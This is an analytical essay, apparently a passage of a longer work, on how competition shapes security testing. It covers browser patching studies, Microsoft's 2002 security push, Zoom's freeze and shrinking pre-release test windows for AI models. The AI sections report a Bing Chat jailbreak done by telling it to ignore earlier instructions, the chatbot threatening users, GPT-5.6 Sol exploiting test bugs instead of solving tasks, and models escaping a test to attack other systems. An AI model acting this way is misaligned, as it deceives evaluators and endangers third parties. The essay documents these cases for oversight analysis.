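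Internet Explorer accounts for 441 of the flaws, about three-quarters. (The paper's counts for the four browsers add up to 596, so at least one is slightly off.) The two programmes and Project Zero supplied about 41 percent of Internet Explorer's publicly listed vulnerabilities from the period but under 3 percent of Chrome's, perhaps because Google found or bought many of Chrome's flaws itself. The result therefore mostly reflects how quickly Microsoft patched Internet Explorer as the number of its competitors rose and fell.

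Jo reports that the benefit of having fewer rivals shrinks or even reverses when the vendor is dominant. In one version of the analysis, losing a rival cut patching time by about 7 percent for most vendors but lengthened it by about 21 percent for a vendor with over 40 percent of the market. That would fit the Internet Explorer 6 years. But the difference was statistically significant only in Jo's negative binomial regressions, which are designed for counts, and not in the ordinary linear ones. In the count regressions, severe flaws also seem to take longer to patch and patching seems to slow over the years, the reverse of the linear results. Data on dominant vendors were also limited, since only about 50 of the flaws belonged to a vendor with more than half the market.

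The study also found that patches came about 50 days sooner when a flaw was disclosed on schedule rather than after the programme's deadline. This difference may overstate the effect of deadlines, because the programmes normally publish a flaw once its patch is out, so a quick patch can itself put the disclosure on schedule.

The published version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), covers 2009 to 2018 and also finds that vendors patched faster in a more concentrated market, but that this benefit weakened when one vendor became too dominant. Eight of its ten years overlap with the earlier version, so it is more of an update than an independent check.

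### Why another study found the opposite

Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) found in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* that competition leads vendors to release patches faster. Their data covered many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005), Arora, Forman and colleagues estimated that competition brought a patch forward by 52 days on average, because customers could compare a slow vendor with a faster one. A second effect, of about 24 days, came from the risk of exposure, because when several vendors have the same flaw, the first to patch it shows attackers where to look in the others' products. A vendor with 10 percent higher sales also patched about two and a half days sooner.

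These numbers are much larger than Jo's 5 days and in the opposite direction, but the two studies define competition differently. Arora and colleagues measure it by how many other vendors have the same flaw, while Jo measures it by how many browsers are on the market. For several years Chrome and Safari used the same page-handling engine, WebKit. Under the first definition, a flaw in WebKit puts Google and Apple in competition to repair it, while a flaw found only in Firefox puts no pressure on Mozilla. Under Jo's definition, all three companies face the same number of rivals if the flaws are reported in the same quarter.

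Both findings could therefore be true. Apple may hurry when Google has just patched a flaw they share, because customers and attackers can both see that Safari is still exposed. But that would be little evidence that Apple would spend more on security if an eighth browser entered the market. The 2010 article even finds an effect from vendors in other markets that share the flaw, whose patches can reveal it even though they don't compete for the same customers.

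Arora and colleagues compare flaws across many vendors, so their results depend less on what happened to one market over ten years. But flaws that affect many vendors may differ from the rest. They could attract more publicity, for example, and that alone would speed up the patches. Jo's data always include at least four browser makers, so they can't show what happens when a monopolist gets its first serious rival. That is where the model predicts the largest gain and where Microsoft's behaviour changed most visibly.

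Both studies also begin measuring only after testing has missed a flaw. Patch speed is a reasonable sign of how much a vendor cares about security, but a poor measure of how long the vendor tested. A browser maker might patch quickly because it has moved its best engineers from checking the next version to repairing the current one. It would then look more careful in either study while shipping more vulnerabilities. To detect this, a researcher would need to know how long each version was tested and how many hours testers spent on it, and browser makers have rarely had a reason to publish those figures.

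## Vendors that stopped feature work to fix security: Microsoft and Zoom

Browser makers rarely said how long they tested, but Microsoft has given figures for Windows. In February 2002 it stopped work on new Windows features so that its engineers could look for vulnerabilities. Bill Gates later told customers how long the halt had lasted, how many people took part and what it cost. Zoom, the video-call company, stopped feature work for 90 days in 2020. Both companies acted after a public embarrassment, and the halts gave them time for testing that they had not scheduled.

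### The worms of 2001

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In July 2001 a worm called Code Red began spreading through a flaw in Internet Information Server (IIS), Microsoft's software for running websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software* cites an ABC News report of more than 300,000 infected computers in two weeks, including some at the US Defense and Justice departments. Microsoft had released a patch about a month earlier, but many customers hadn't installed it.

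Nimda followed in September. CERT/CC (2001), an American centre for computer emergencies, warned that it could infect computers through email attachments or visits to websites on infected servers.

Within days John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, advised companies hit by both worms to look at other web servers immediately. Part of his reasoning, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001), was that IIS patches arrived "almost weekly" and installing them made the server more expensive to own. The Register (2001) reported that Gartner also recommended holding off on .NET, the new product line on which Microsoft was staking its future. Sun, a rival, cut the price of its web server from $1,495 to $942 for customers who switched, according to eWeek's *Sun Makes A Play for Nervous MS Server Users*.

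Few customers left. eWeek's *Microsoft IIS* (2002) reported that mass defections "did not materialize". Figures from the tracking firm Netcraft, quoted by Baseline, show that IIS lost some active servers between July and September but gained a percentage point of market share in the last two months of the year, ending it with 30.75 percent. Microsoft was therefore reacting mainly to the risk that customers would leave. *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001) reports that in late September and early October, Microsoft's Windows division held conference calls with key customers and reviewed its own security tools.

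A vendor can also lose sales without losing customers. In 2003, Pescatore told CRN in *Security Flaws Emerge As Business Shortcoming For Microsoft* that wary companies might upgrade their software every four years instead of every three. Microsoft's upgrade sales to those companies would then fall by a quarter.

### Gates's order and the Windows security push

Microsoft paused development of .NET to work on security before it did the same with Windows, a larger product. Michael Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the .NET security team showed him some bugs in October 2001. They were worrying enough to prompt the pause, during which the company trained the staff and searched for more bugs. Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, told DevX that between one and two thousand people were involved. In December his group drew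 up a similar plan for Windows, and senior managers approved it.

Gates sent his memo to all full-time staff on 15 January 2002, after that approval. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed it in full. He told employees to "choose security" when they had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues. He argued on commercial grounds that great features "won't matter unless customers trust our software". He didn't mention Gartner or name any company as a threat.

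The memo probably made the Windows plan much harder to resist, though it did not start the plan. Howard later wrote for Microsoft that big changes in a large software company happen only when the boss demands them. Lipner said that security work in every development group "simply wouldn't have happened" without the initiative. BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012), by another former insider, describes security as a low priority before the memo. All three worked on security at Microsoft, so they had some reason to see the memo as a turning point.

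In the last week of January, about four people trained 8,500 others to write secure code, in ten sessions in a room that held 950. On 1 February, everyone who worked on Windows stopped developing it. They began with threat models, then reviewed code, attacked the product themselves and looked for features they could switch off. Each file in Windows had a database entry that a named developer had to sign. Sample code doesn't run as part of Windows, but it got the highest priority because outside programmers copy it, along with any flaws, into their own products.

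By the end of March the teams had a list of design changes and vulnerabilities. They then returned to their normal schedule to finish and test the repairs. Teams on other products, including Office and the database program SQL Server, also stopped feature work for one to two months each between March and July.

Microsoft planned to suspend Windows feature work for one month, according to Cherry's *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (2002). In July, Gates told customers that the estimate had been 30 days and that the work had taken nearly twice as long, according to CRN's *Gates Issues Security Progress Report* (2002). IT World Canada's *Gates celebrates Trustworthy Computing in e-mail* reports that his January 2003 email gave 10 weeks, perhaps because he was now including the training. If 8,500 people worked 40 hours a week for eight weeks, they spent about 2.7 million hours on the security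 work.

### What the halt cost

Gates put the cost at more than $100 million, and *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) attributes most of it to the pause in writing code. That is about $12,000 per engineer, equivalent to $70,000 a year, so the figure probably covers little more than their pay. Microsoft's revenue that financial year was about $28 billion, so the halt cost less than two days' revenue. The company spent about $200 million on Windows security over the whole year.

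The halt's larger effect may have been a further delay to Windows .NET Server, later renamed Windows Server 2003, which was already late. Microsoft had hoped to release it by the end of 2001 and had postponed it to the first half of 2002 before the halt began. In March 2002 it postponed the release again, to the second half of the year. In its statement in eWeek's *Security Initiative Delays .Net Server--Again*, Microsoft mentioned both thorough testing and the new focus on security. Cherry (2002), in *Windows .NET Server Delayed*, thought other development problems might also be involved.

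The date then slipped again, and Microsoft released the product in April 2003, about ten months after the middle of 2002. Redmond Magazine's *Windows Server 2003 Delayed* (2002) noted that the security work was originally supposed to delay it only until the end of 2002. The halt took two months, and the repairs that followed must have taken more, but nobody has published a breakdown.

Customers didn't seem to mind waiting. CRN's *Windows.Net Server 2003 Pushed Back To April* reports that resellers met the last delay "with a yawn", because companies were spending little on computers. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of Microsoft's server customers were still using Windows NT 4, which dated from 1996. A customer who needed a new server could buy Windows 2000 in the meantime, so Microsoft would not lose the sale.

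In the release-time formula, Microsoft had a low cost of delay (c3), and it had just learned from the worms that missed flaws were more expensive than it had thought (c2). Both favour longer testing. With Internet Explorer 6, however, Microsoft's dominance left it little reason to build a new version. It did have reason to improve its server, because it wanted to sell a new one and its customers had told it what was wrong with the old one.

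### Making the extra testing permanent

Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) was an attempt to add testing hours to every release, whereas a halt in feature work adds them only once. *Inside the Windows Security Push* (Lipner and Howard, 2023) traces its origin to the 2002 halt. Microsoft made the SDL mandatory in 2004.

Lipner and Howard admitted in 2005 that the halt had squeezed work that belonged at several stages of development into two months. It took place near the end of the project only because Windows had reached that stage when the order came. Microsoft kept a late round of review in the SDL but moved threat modelling to the design stage, before the team could build mistakes into the product.

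The rules applied to any software that handled personal information, connected to a network or was likely to be used in an organisation. Microsoft exempted programs such as games for very young children. Each product team got a security advisor, known internally as a "security buddy", who followed the project from planning to release and warned managers if the security work was falling behind. A team could also set itself an extra condition for shipping, such as a period in which no outsider reported a flaw that affected the new version.

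The release gate, the Final Security Review, came into use in late 2002 and early 2003, in time for Windows Server 2003. Reviewers went back over bugs the team had first labelled as security problems and then dismissed. They also checked whether the product was vulnerable to flaws recently found in similar software. According to Lipner and Howard, the review significantly affected which features Windows Server 2003 switched on by default.

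### Did the software get safer?

Microsoft reported in 2004 that it had issued 40 "critical" or "important" security bulletins for Windows 2000 Server in its first 320 days on the market, and 9 for Windows Server 2003, a fall of 78 percent. A bulletin announces a flaw and its patch. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives 62 and 24, a fall of 61 percent. In 2005 Microsoft claimed 63 percent fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in the first year.

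These figures are consistent with each other, but they are weak evidence that the extra testing worked. Microsoft did the counting and rated the severity of the flaws itself. It had no formal severity ratings when Windows 2000 came out, so it rated those bulletins afterwards. One bulletin can also cover several flaws, so a company can publish fewer bulletins without having fewer flaws.

Windows 2000 Server was also more exposed because it normally installed the web server, while Windows Server 2003 left it out unless the customer asked for it. A flaw in something that most customers don't run does less damage and may get a lower rating. This makes customers safer, but changing a default setting doesn't require thousands of people to read code. Slow sales could also have given researchers less reason to study the new product. But by 2003 the worms had probably led more people to look for flaws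 in Microsoft's software, in which case the count would understate the real improvement.

Microsoft also compared SQL Server bulletins from the 24 months before and the 24 months after an update that included the results of the SQL Server team's security push. This avoids comparing two products, although the number of flaws left to find may fall as a product ages anyway. Lipner and Howard called the results encouraging but said it was too early for conclusive claims.

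The security push missed some serious flaws. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP that was also in Windows Server 2003, which had been released four months earlier. Microsoft had built Server 2003 with a compiler option that usually makes this kind of attack crash the program rather than take it over. Another worm, Slammer, hit SQL Server in January 2003, but a patch had been available for months, so longer testing at that stage wouldn't have helped.

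*Musings* (;login:, 2020) says the halt "didn't work" because customers still had to install patches frequently. That is a harsh standard, since Lipner and Howard never expected to remove every flaw. Even *Musings* agrees that the worms slowed down. The figures are consistent with a large improvement, but nobody can say how much of it came from the two-month halt, the later gate or the new default settings.

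### The login flaw and the cloud contest

Two decades later, critics accused Microsoft of returning to its old priorities. In June 2024 the news organisation ProPublica published an account by Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft security specialist. Harris said that in 2016 he found a weakness in a Microsoft product that lets employees sign in once to use both their office network and cloud services. An attacker who had broken into the office server could steal the key it used to confirm users' identities, then forge a login for almost anyone.

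Harris wanted Microsoft to warn customers and suggest switching off the single sign-on until engineers had a better solution. He said managers refused, partly because the warning could alarm the US government while Microsoft was competing for its cloud business, including a Pentagon contract worth up to $10 billion. Russian hackers later used the weakness to take data from US agencies in the SolarWinds attack, which became public in December 2020.

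Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings but defended its decision, saying that the issue had been assessed in several reviews and that its judgement matched the industry consensus. Its security staff had reasoned that an attacker needed control of the office server first, so the weakness did not cross a boundary that Microsoft had promised to defend. This reasoning has some merit, but it would not have reassured a customer who expected a break-in at the office to go no further.

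The evidence for the commercial motive comes mainly from Harris and former colleagues. If they are right, competitive pressure affected Microsoft's decision about warning customers rather than the length of its testing. Microsoft knew about the weakness for years, and more testing would not have changed what its managers thought a warning would cost. In 2001 a customer unhappy with IIS could install Apache, but a government department that uses Microsoft for email, documents and logins would find it much harder to leave. Microsoft may therefore have worried more about winning the next contract than about losing the present one.

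In April 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, reported on a different attack. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including the State Department, from which they took about 60,000 messages. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it long before the attack. It replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the process caused a major cloud outage.

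The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and that its security culture was inadequate. It quoted Gates's memo and said the company had drifted from it. It also found that other large cloud providers had protections Microsoft lacked. Those providers were competing for the same customers, so competition alone can't explain Microsoft's failure. The board advised Microsoft's leaders to consider putting security ahead of new cloud features until they had made substantial security improvements.

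### The Secure Future Initiative and Recall

Microsoft had started its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it after the report. On 3 May 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security when it conflicted with another priority, even if that delayed new features. Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. In an April 2025 progress report, it said it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the work for 11 months. That is about 22 times the labour of the 2002 halt, though Microsoft is a much larger company now and the 34,000 figure is its own. By then, it considered five of its 28 objectives nearly complete.

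Microsoft didn't stop feature work across a whole division this time, as it had in 2002. Seventeen days after Nadella's memo, it announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes screenshots every few seconds and makes their contents searchable. New laptops were to ship with it on 18 June. Security researchers who tried an early copy found that Recall kept the text from these screenshots in a database that other programs run by the same user could read, so malicious software could copy months of someone's activity at once.

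A threat model should have caught this, since the database was the most obvious thing to protect. Microsoft had kept Recall out of its usual public testing programme before the announcement, so outsiders did some of the checking that a release gate is meant to do. Microsoft first made the feature optional and added encryption, then withdrew it for further testing five days before the launch. Recall reached ordinary users in April 2025.

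The laptops still went on sale on the planned day. Microsoft had announced Recall as a main attraction, but it could postpone the feature without delaying the product, as Mozilla did with unfinished parts of Firefox. The ten months of extra testing therefore caused fairly little disruption.

### Zoom's 90 days

Zoom's daily meeting participants rose from about 10 million in December 2019 to over 200 million in March 2020, when the pandemic closed offices and schools. Its security problems were becoming public at the same time. Strangers broke into lessons and shouted abuse. Researchers found flaws in the Mac and Windows versions, and reporters discovered that Zoom's calls lacked the end-to-end encryption it advertised, which would have prevented even Zoom from listening.

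On 1 April 2020 Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, announced a 90-day feature freeze and moved all of the company's engineers to security, safety and privacy. SpaceX had already banned Zoom, and a few days later New York City's schools told teachers to stop using it. The schools allowed it again in May, after Zoom made changes. That reversal is better evidence of a customer rewarding security work than anything in the IIS case, where customers mostly stayed whatever Microsoft did.

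The order came from the top in both companies. At Microsoft it came from Gates, who by 2002 was chairman, while Steve Ballmer was chief executive. A team that stopped adding features on its own would have to explain its missed targets to managers who still wanted the features. Both firms also had customers who could switch to a competitor, and enough income to delay new features. Without an order from the top, a public security failure may not be enough to stop feature work. Netscape had such a failure in 1995, and its customers could leave, but it fixed the flaw and carried on with the next version.

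Zoom froze feature work while Microsoft and Google were both promoting rival video services, and Google soon made its own free to everyone. But people were signing up for Zoom's existing product, and the company could keep selling it while engineers repaired it on Zoom's servers and sent out new versions of the app. Its revenue in the three months to July 2020 was $663.5 million, more than four times the figure a year earlier. A company that has not launched yet earns nothing from its product during a freeze, so Zoom's example is little help in judging how long such a company could afford to wait.

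By the end of the 90 days, Zoom had strengthened its encryption, turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default for many users, and hired outside firms to attack its software. It counted more than 100 new features related to security, safety or privacy, though end-to-end encryption took until October. Zoom did not publish before-and-after vulnerability counts that would show how much safer the product had become. In April 2021, two researchers at a hacking contest took over a computer through the Zoom app by combining three flaws.

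## How long conversational AI models were tested before launch

AI developers reveal more about their testing than browser makers did, because system cards and outside evaluators' reports sometimes include dates. But most of these dates show how long an outside group had the model, and the developer's own staff usually start testing earlier. Figures for internal testing come mainly from employees who spoke to newspapers anonymously.

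### Bing Chat and Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over it. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, presented Bing Chat and began admitting people from a waiting list. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google respond.

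Microsoft said that its staff and OpenAI's had red-teamed both the model and the search product built on it. It had also tried a chatbot codenamed Sydney on users in India and elsewhere. One of them complained on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022 that the chatbot was rude. In 2024 Microsoft confirmed to the New York Times, after first denying it, that some of these trials had used an early version of GPT-4. A safety board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI had not reviewed those trials beforehand.

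Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, was the first to jailbreak Bing Chat, about a day after its launch. He told it to ignore its earlier instructions, and it printed the confidential rules that Microsoft had written for it. Over the following week other users received insults and threats from the chatbot. On 16 February the New York Times published a two-hour conversation in which its replies to the columnist Kevin Roose included declarations of love and advice to leave his wife. The next day Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions, explaining that long conversations could confuse the model.

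*Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, as telling Axios that month, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." He was partly right, since a million users will try things that a few dozen testers never think of. But testers could have tried what Liu and Roose did within the first week of testing, since Liu needed one short message and Roose one evening.

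In March Microsoft confirmed that Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI said it had spent six months making safer. The model behind this embarrassing launch therefore had the longest known testing period of any OpenAI model. Most of that time was spent on the model rather than on the new product built around it.

Google took longer, releasing Bard to the public on 21 March, six weeks after announcing it. Its first advertisement for Bard contained a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, and on 8 February its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value. Before the launch, Google gave Bard to outside "trusted testers" and asked employees to spend two to four hours each trying it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said 80,000 employees had helped by launch day. At two hours each, that would be 160,000 hours of testing, although few of these employees were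 trying to attack the product.

Bloomberg reported in April that one Google employee had called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Others had received dangerous advice from Bard on scuba diving and landing a plane. According to Bloomberg, Google's risk reviewers concluded that Bard was not ready, and the head of its responsible innovation team, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who chose a limited launch labelled as an experiment.

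Bard's bad scuba advice was an accidental error, not a vulnerability, so the launch is weak evidence about Google's security testing. It is better evidence about release gates, because the reviewers objected after Google had publicly announced the product, when a refusal would have been most embarrassing.

### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. A July 2024 Washington Post article, reprinted by the Sun Journal, reported that OpenAI's leaders had set a May release date and invited staff to a launch party before testing began. The tests for catastrophic risks took one week, and three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry.

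An unnamed OpenAI representative confirmed the one-week figure. He conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough. He said the team had also done practice runs in the weeks beforehand and had human evaluators waiting in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, the team had agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

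The fallback plan let OpenAI keep its launch date without committing to the newest version, much as Microsoft later sold its new laptops without Recall. The plan could only help with problems that testers could find in a week. The Safety Advisory Group was also warned that it would have little time to analyse the results, so the deadline limited the review before release as well as the tests.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future. Many employees had expected GPT-4o to pass anyway but, according to the article, were dismayed that the company treated its new protocol as an afterthought. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned in February, said he had seen a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

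Outside testers had longer with GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's system card, red teamers had access to various versions from early March to late June 2024, including about ten weeks before the launch. Whether OpenAI appears to have rushed the model therefore depends on whether someone cites the week or the ten weeks.

### From six months to a few days

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, who contrasted those few days with the six months that testers had for GPT-4. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI released five days after the newspaper's report, had less than a week.

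Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that, according to one person who had worked on GPT-4, tests didn't uncover some dangerous capabilities until two months in. The article doesn't identify these capabilities. If the testers had stopped after a week, they would presumably have missed them. But they were inventing their methods as they went along, and a test that took two months to think of may take an afternoon to repeat on the next model. The two months are therefore a better guide to the time needed to find a new kind of danger than to check for a known one.

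The newspaper's sources also criticised OpenAI's choice of tests and model versions. OpenAI had promised to retrain models on specialist data, such as material about biological weapons, to see how dangerous a determined user could make them. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Testers also often received *checkpoints*, versions saved during a model's development. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

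OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required retraining, and that the company followed best practice and documented what it did. Its reported reply includes no figures for the amount of testing that automation added. Automation can easily run more test questions in a night than a person could ask in six months, but people still have to choose what to test.

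### Test windows on record

An AI model compiled the list called miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, and a person checked only some of the entries, so it would be odd to rely on the list alone.

The list quotes the system cards and evaluators' reports it draws on, and several entries match the original documents. It leaves out every model whose testers gave no dates, so miclchen warns that the list may not represent the industry.

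The table below combines it with those documents and the newspaper accounts. OpenAI's system card for o3 and METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, give dates directly, as does SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks. "Autonomy" means the ability to carry out long tasks without human help. AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.

| Model and launch | Window | Tester | Version | Kind of testing | Who gave the figure |
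|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About 6 months | OpenAI and outside experts | Several | Red teaming, dangerous capabilities | OpenAI and unnamed insiders |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | "A number of weeks" | Outside groups | February checkpoint | Not stated | Google, via miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 1 week | OpenAI | Newest version | Catastrophic risks | Unnamed insiders and unnamed OpenAI representative |
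| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About 10 weeks before launch | Outside red teamers | Several | Red teaming | Inferred from OpenAI's dates by miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 6 days | METR | Not stated | Autonomy, AI research | METR, via miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 7 days | METR | Earlier checkpoint | Not stated | OpenAI, via miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | About 1 week | METR | Not stated | Not stated | METR, via miclchen |
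| o3, April 2025 | 15 days or 3 weeks | METR | Earlier checkpoints | Autonomy | OpenAI (15 days); METR, via miclchen (3 weeks) |
| o3, April 2025 | Under 1 week | Some testers | Not stated | "Safety testing" | Unnamed insiders |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 weeks | METR | Not stated | Not stated | METR, via miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 7 days or less | AISI | Early snapshot | Not stated | Anthropic, via miclchen |
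| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 10 days | METR | Early, then final | Autonomy, AI research | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8 days | AISI | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic, via miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 working days | AISI | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic, via miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 8 days | SecureBio | Two checkpoints | Biology | SecureBio |
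| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Gap | METR | Final | Autonomy | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Gap | – | – | – | – |
| Google, xAI and Chinese models of 2026 | Gap | – | – | – | – |

The six months for GPT-4 cover a whole programme of testing and repair, whereas most of the later figures cover only one outside group's access to the model. Comparing them makes the decline look steeper than it was. Following one tester over time is fairer. METR's testing time with OpenAI's models grew for about a year and then shrank. It had six days with o1-preview, seven with GPT-4.5, two or three weeks with o3, three weeks with GPT-5 and ten days with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

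Beth Barnes, who runs METR, said that increased access from OpenAI had allowed a more meaningful evaluation of GPT-5 than of past models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. AISI had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8 days with Opus 4.5 and only 3 working days with Opus 4.6. Three testing periods are too few to establish a trend.

For Chinese developers, the best available dates are for tests done after release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 that METR ran without DeepSeek's involvement and published in February and March 2025, six or seven weeks after each model came out. Both are open-weight models, so DeepSeek could not have recalled them if METR had found a serious problem. DeepSeek may have tested the models itself before release, but these dates don't show for how long.

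### What testers can't do in three weeks

Evaluators can try known jailbreaks, standard red-teaming methods and public benchmarks in three weeks or less, so Charnock and colleagues expect them to find mainly the obvious problems. It usually takes longer to build the specialised software a model needs to show what it can do on long tasks, or to repeat a test often enough to rule out luck. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5 percent of attempts, evaluators who run ten attempts have about a 60 percent chance of seeing no successes. With sixty attempts, the chance falls to about 5 percent. Rushed testing can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, when nobody has time to check a surprising result.

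Some testers have run out of time. METR said it could not confidently set an upper limit on the o1 models' abilities while it had access, partly because many of the models' failures looked fixable. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

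METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how much of a window can disappear:

- On 4 November 2025 METR received an early checkpoint.
- On 7 November it received another one.
- On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat this second checkpoint as final.
- On 12 November OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally run the tests again.
- On 14 November METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

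METR describes this as a two-week evaluation, but it collected its main results after the bug notice, which came only two days before the preliminary report. METR could still use the earlier days to set up its tests and study the early version. It also had OpenAI's written assurances about how the company had trained the model, though it did not verify them.

Testers who share a connection to the model can also get less done than the number of days suggests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that several testers often share one connection with a cap on its use. Suppose a test needs 10,000 questions and a group's share of the cap is 1,000 a day. The test takes ten days, and the group can't shorten it by hiring more testers, as it could with ordinary software.

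Harder tests cost money too. Someone asked the evaluation company EquiStamp to build a cybersecurity test in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. Its chief executive told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them could cost up to $2 million before anyone runs it.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol might have been inconclusive even with more days of testing. METR (2026) had the final version and could read the model's unedited reasoning. It wanted to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts, but the model often exploited bugs in the tests instead of solving the tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if these attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes, and METR considered neither figure robust. It needed tests that were harder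 to cheat on. These take time to build, but evaluators could prepare them before a model arrives.

Longer testing periods are expensive for the developer, because staff have to supervise the evaluators and the launch may have to wait. If a developer freezes a model and gives outside evaluators 20 working days, the minimum that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most tests, it may give up four weeks of sales. It can avoid the delay only by having the evaluators test an earlier version. Deeper access also risks leaking technical secrets. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce some of these burdens by agreeing on standard terms in advance and appointing one person to deal with evaluators, neither of which requires a later launch.

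### Late and missing system cards

Outsiders can judge a test window only if the developer publishes information about it. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its system card in August. In 2025 it released Deep Research, a tool that writes research reports, about three weeks before publishing its system card. Google also took about three weeks to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its model card in August. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. In 2026 its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro.

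A late card doesn't prove that the tests were late or short, since the developer may have finished them and been slow to write them up. But customers had to decide whether to use these products before they could read the results, and by the time the card appeared, newspapers were usually covering the next model.

Even a system card published promptly may include little about how long the model was tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before release. Those partners were trying the model on real work, as beta users do, and few of them were probably looking for ways to misuse it.

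Outside evaluators' reports provide some of the best testing dates, but evaluators need the developer's permission to publish them. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. It also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

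### "On time" at OpenAI in 2026

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. They did so months before the incidents of July 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked other companies' systems. Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman reported the warnings in the New York Times on 29 September 2026, and the Straits Times carried their article as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

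Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the fuller text in DT Next. The two employees said that OpenAI introduced no additional security measures. The newspaper had seen messages, so the account doesn't rest entirely on memory, though the employees remained anonymous. (The New York Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which the article discloses.)

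OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some development while it strengthened its research and testing.

The employees asked for safer tests, not longer ones, but more monitoring would probably have slowed the tests and so required extra time anyway. A deadline can therefore make testing more dangerous even if no tests are cut. This matters more for AI than for most software, which is unlikely to attack anyone during testing.

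### Whether rivals shortened the windows

The link between competition and launch timing is clearest in the chatbot releases of 2023. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that he was challenging Google, and Google treated ChatGPT as an emergency. Without that competition, both companies would probably have launched their chatbots later. It is harder to say how much longer they would have tested them, because they might have spent the extra months building features.

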